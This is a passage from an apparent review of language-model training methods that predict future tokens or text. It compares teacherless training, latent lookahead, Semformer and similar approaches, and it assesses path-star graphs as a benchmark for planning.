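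Thankaraj and colleagues fine-tuned models on TinyStories, where the copied piece was a later sentence with a note of how far ahead it would come, and had GPT-4 judge the results. When the user supplied a goal sentence, GPT-4 preferred the new model's stories 76.5% of the time over those of a next-token model that had received examples in its prompt. Without a goal, it preferred the new model's stories only 40.4% of the time (95% interval 36.2% to 44.5%). Training on future sentences made the model easier to steer but slightly worse at ordinary storytelling, as judged by GPT-4. GPT-4's explanations mostly concerned the endings, where better planning should have shown.

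### Latent lookahead and other approaches

Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, let the model look ahead before it chooses a token. At chosen positions, the model feeds its final internal state back in as an extra input and runs again, repeating this several times without choosing any tokens. Each extra position has to predict one of the upcoming true tokens. The extra positions can all use information from one another, so what the model computes about a later token can change its prediction of the next one.

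As in teacherless training, the true future tokens are absent from the input, but the model's own states replace the dummies. The process also runs when the model is in use, which slows generation. On 9 × 9 Sudoku, accuracy rose from 12.5% with next-token training to 35.5%. On ProsQA, a test of logical reasoning over chains of statements, it rose from 80.5% to 91.8%, and on mazes from 18.5% to 21.5%.

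Adding the same number of uninformative tokens did not help on 9 × 9 Sudoku and helped only a little on the other two tasks. But this control does not separate the effect of lookahead from that of extra computation, because only the repeated runs give the model more sequential steps. Keeping the repeated runs but removing the future targets would show how much the targets contribute.

Some methods change the order of prediction. Kitouni and colleagues' *The Factorization Curse* (2024) uses random masking similar to that of diffusion models, so the model learns to predict tokens from different parts of the text. This could help with path-star graphs, which are easy to solve from right to left. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that random masking would not solve their circle task, because no edge in a shuffled circle is a better starting point than any other.

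Semformer, by Yin and colleagues, adds planning tokens and trains their states to predict a compressed representation of the coming text. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, learns this representation. Mahajan and colleagues point out that only the planning tokens receive this training signal, whereas their own summaries apply at every position. *The Belief State Transformer* uses two encoders, one for the text before a gap and one for the text after it. The model uses their combined states to predict the token just after the first part and the token just before the second. It therefore learns to write towards a known ending, but it needs its own procedure for generating text.

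The table compares the methods with the most detailed results. The true earlier tokens stay in the input in every case.

| Method | What the model predicts besides the next token | Result on graphs or puzzles | Result on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token order | How soon each token will appear | Solves five paths of five nodes | Better on most general tests at 7 billion parameters |
| Bag of words | Which tokens will appear | Solves two paths of eight nodes | Mixed at 8 billion |
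| Learned summary | The state of a right-to-left model | Learns sibling discovery faster | Best overall at 8 billion, for twice the computation |
| Trelawney | A copied piece of later text | Solves 20 paths of five nodes | Stories easier to steer, slightly worse without a goal |
| Latent lookahead | Several tokens, from its own fed-back states | Large gains on Sudoku and ProsQA | – |

### Path-star graphs as a benchmark

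Success on path-star graphs has been a poor predictor of gains on text. Token-order prediction did well on both. The bag-of-words method learned eight-node paths perfectly, but with a window of 100 tokens it scored 5.6 points below next-token training on ARC-Easy and 7.2 points below on ARC-Challenge. Four parallel heads solved three of the four star graphs that Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji tried, but the corresponding 7-billion-parameter language model scored below next-token training on most general benchmarks.

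Failure on a minimal task also predicts little about results on more complex ones. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that minimal tasks are most valuable as a base case, since a method that fails on them will also fail on more complex tasks, but teacher forcing is a counterexample. Small networks trained with it do no better than chance on path-star graphs, yet an 8-billion-parameter model trained the same way did as well on GSM8K as any of the alternatives in the table. Most math problems come with solutions whose steps a model can write in order, so they don't require the same hidden computation.

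The graph task is also difficult for reasons other than lookahead. If Frydenlund is right that the task lacks practice on shorter traces, a method can solve it just by supplying that practice, which ordinary text may already contain. Results also depend on model size. Thankaraj and colleagues found that a pretrained Llama model with 3 billion parameters perfectly learned graphs with two or five paths of five nodes each under plain next-token training, while the 1-billion-parameter version only guessed. An improvement on the smallest graphs is therefore weak evidence about what a larger model needs, although the 3-billion-parameter model still guessed on graphs with 20 paths of five nodes or two paths of ten.

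A more useful benchmark would include some future tokens that are irrelevant or impossible to predict. The longer version of sibling discovery does, and in Mahajan and colleagues' experiments its results matched those on text better than the path-star results did. The learned summary outperformed the bag of words on it, as it did on most tests of the 8-billion-parameter models. The path-star results did not show that a long bag of words could do harm.
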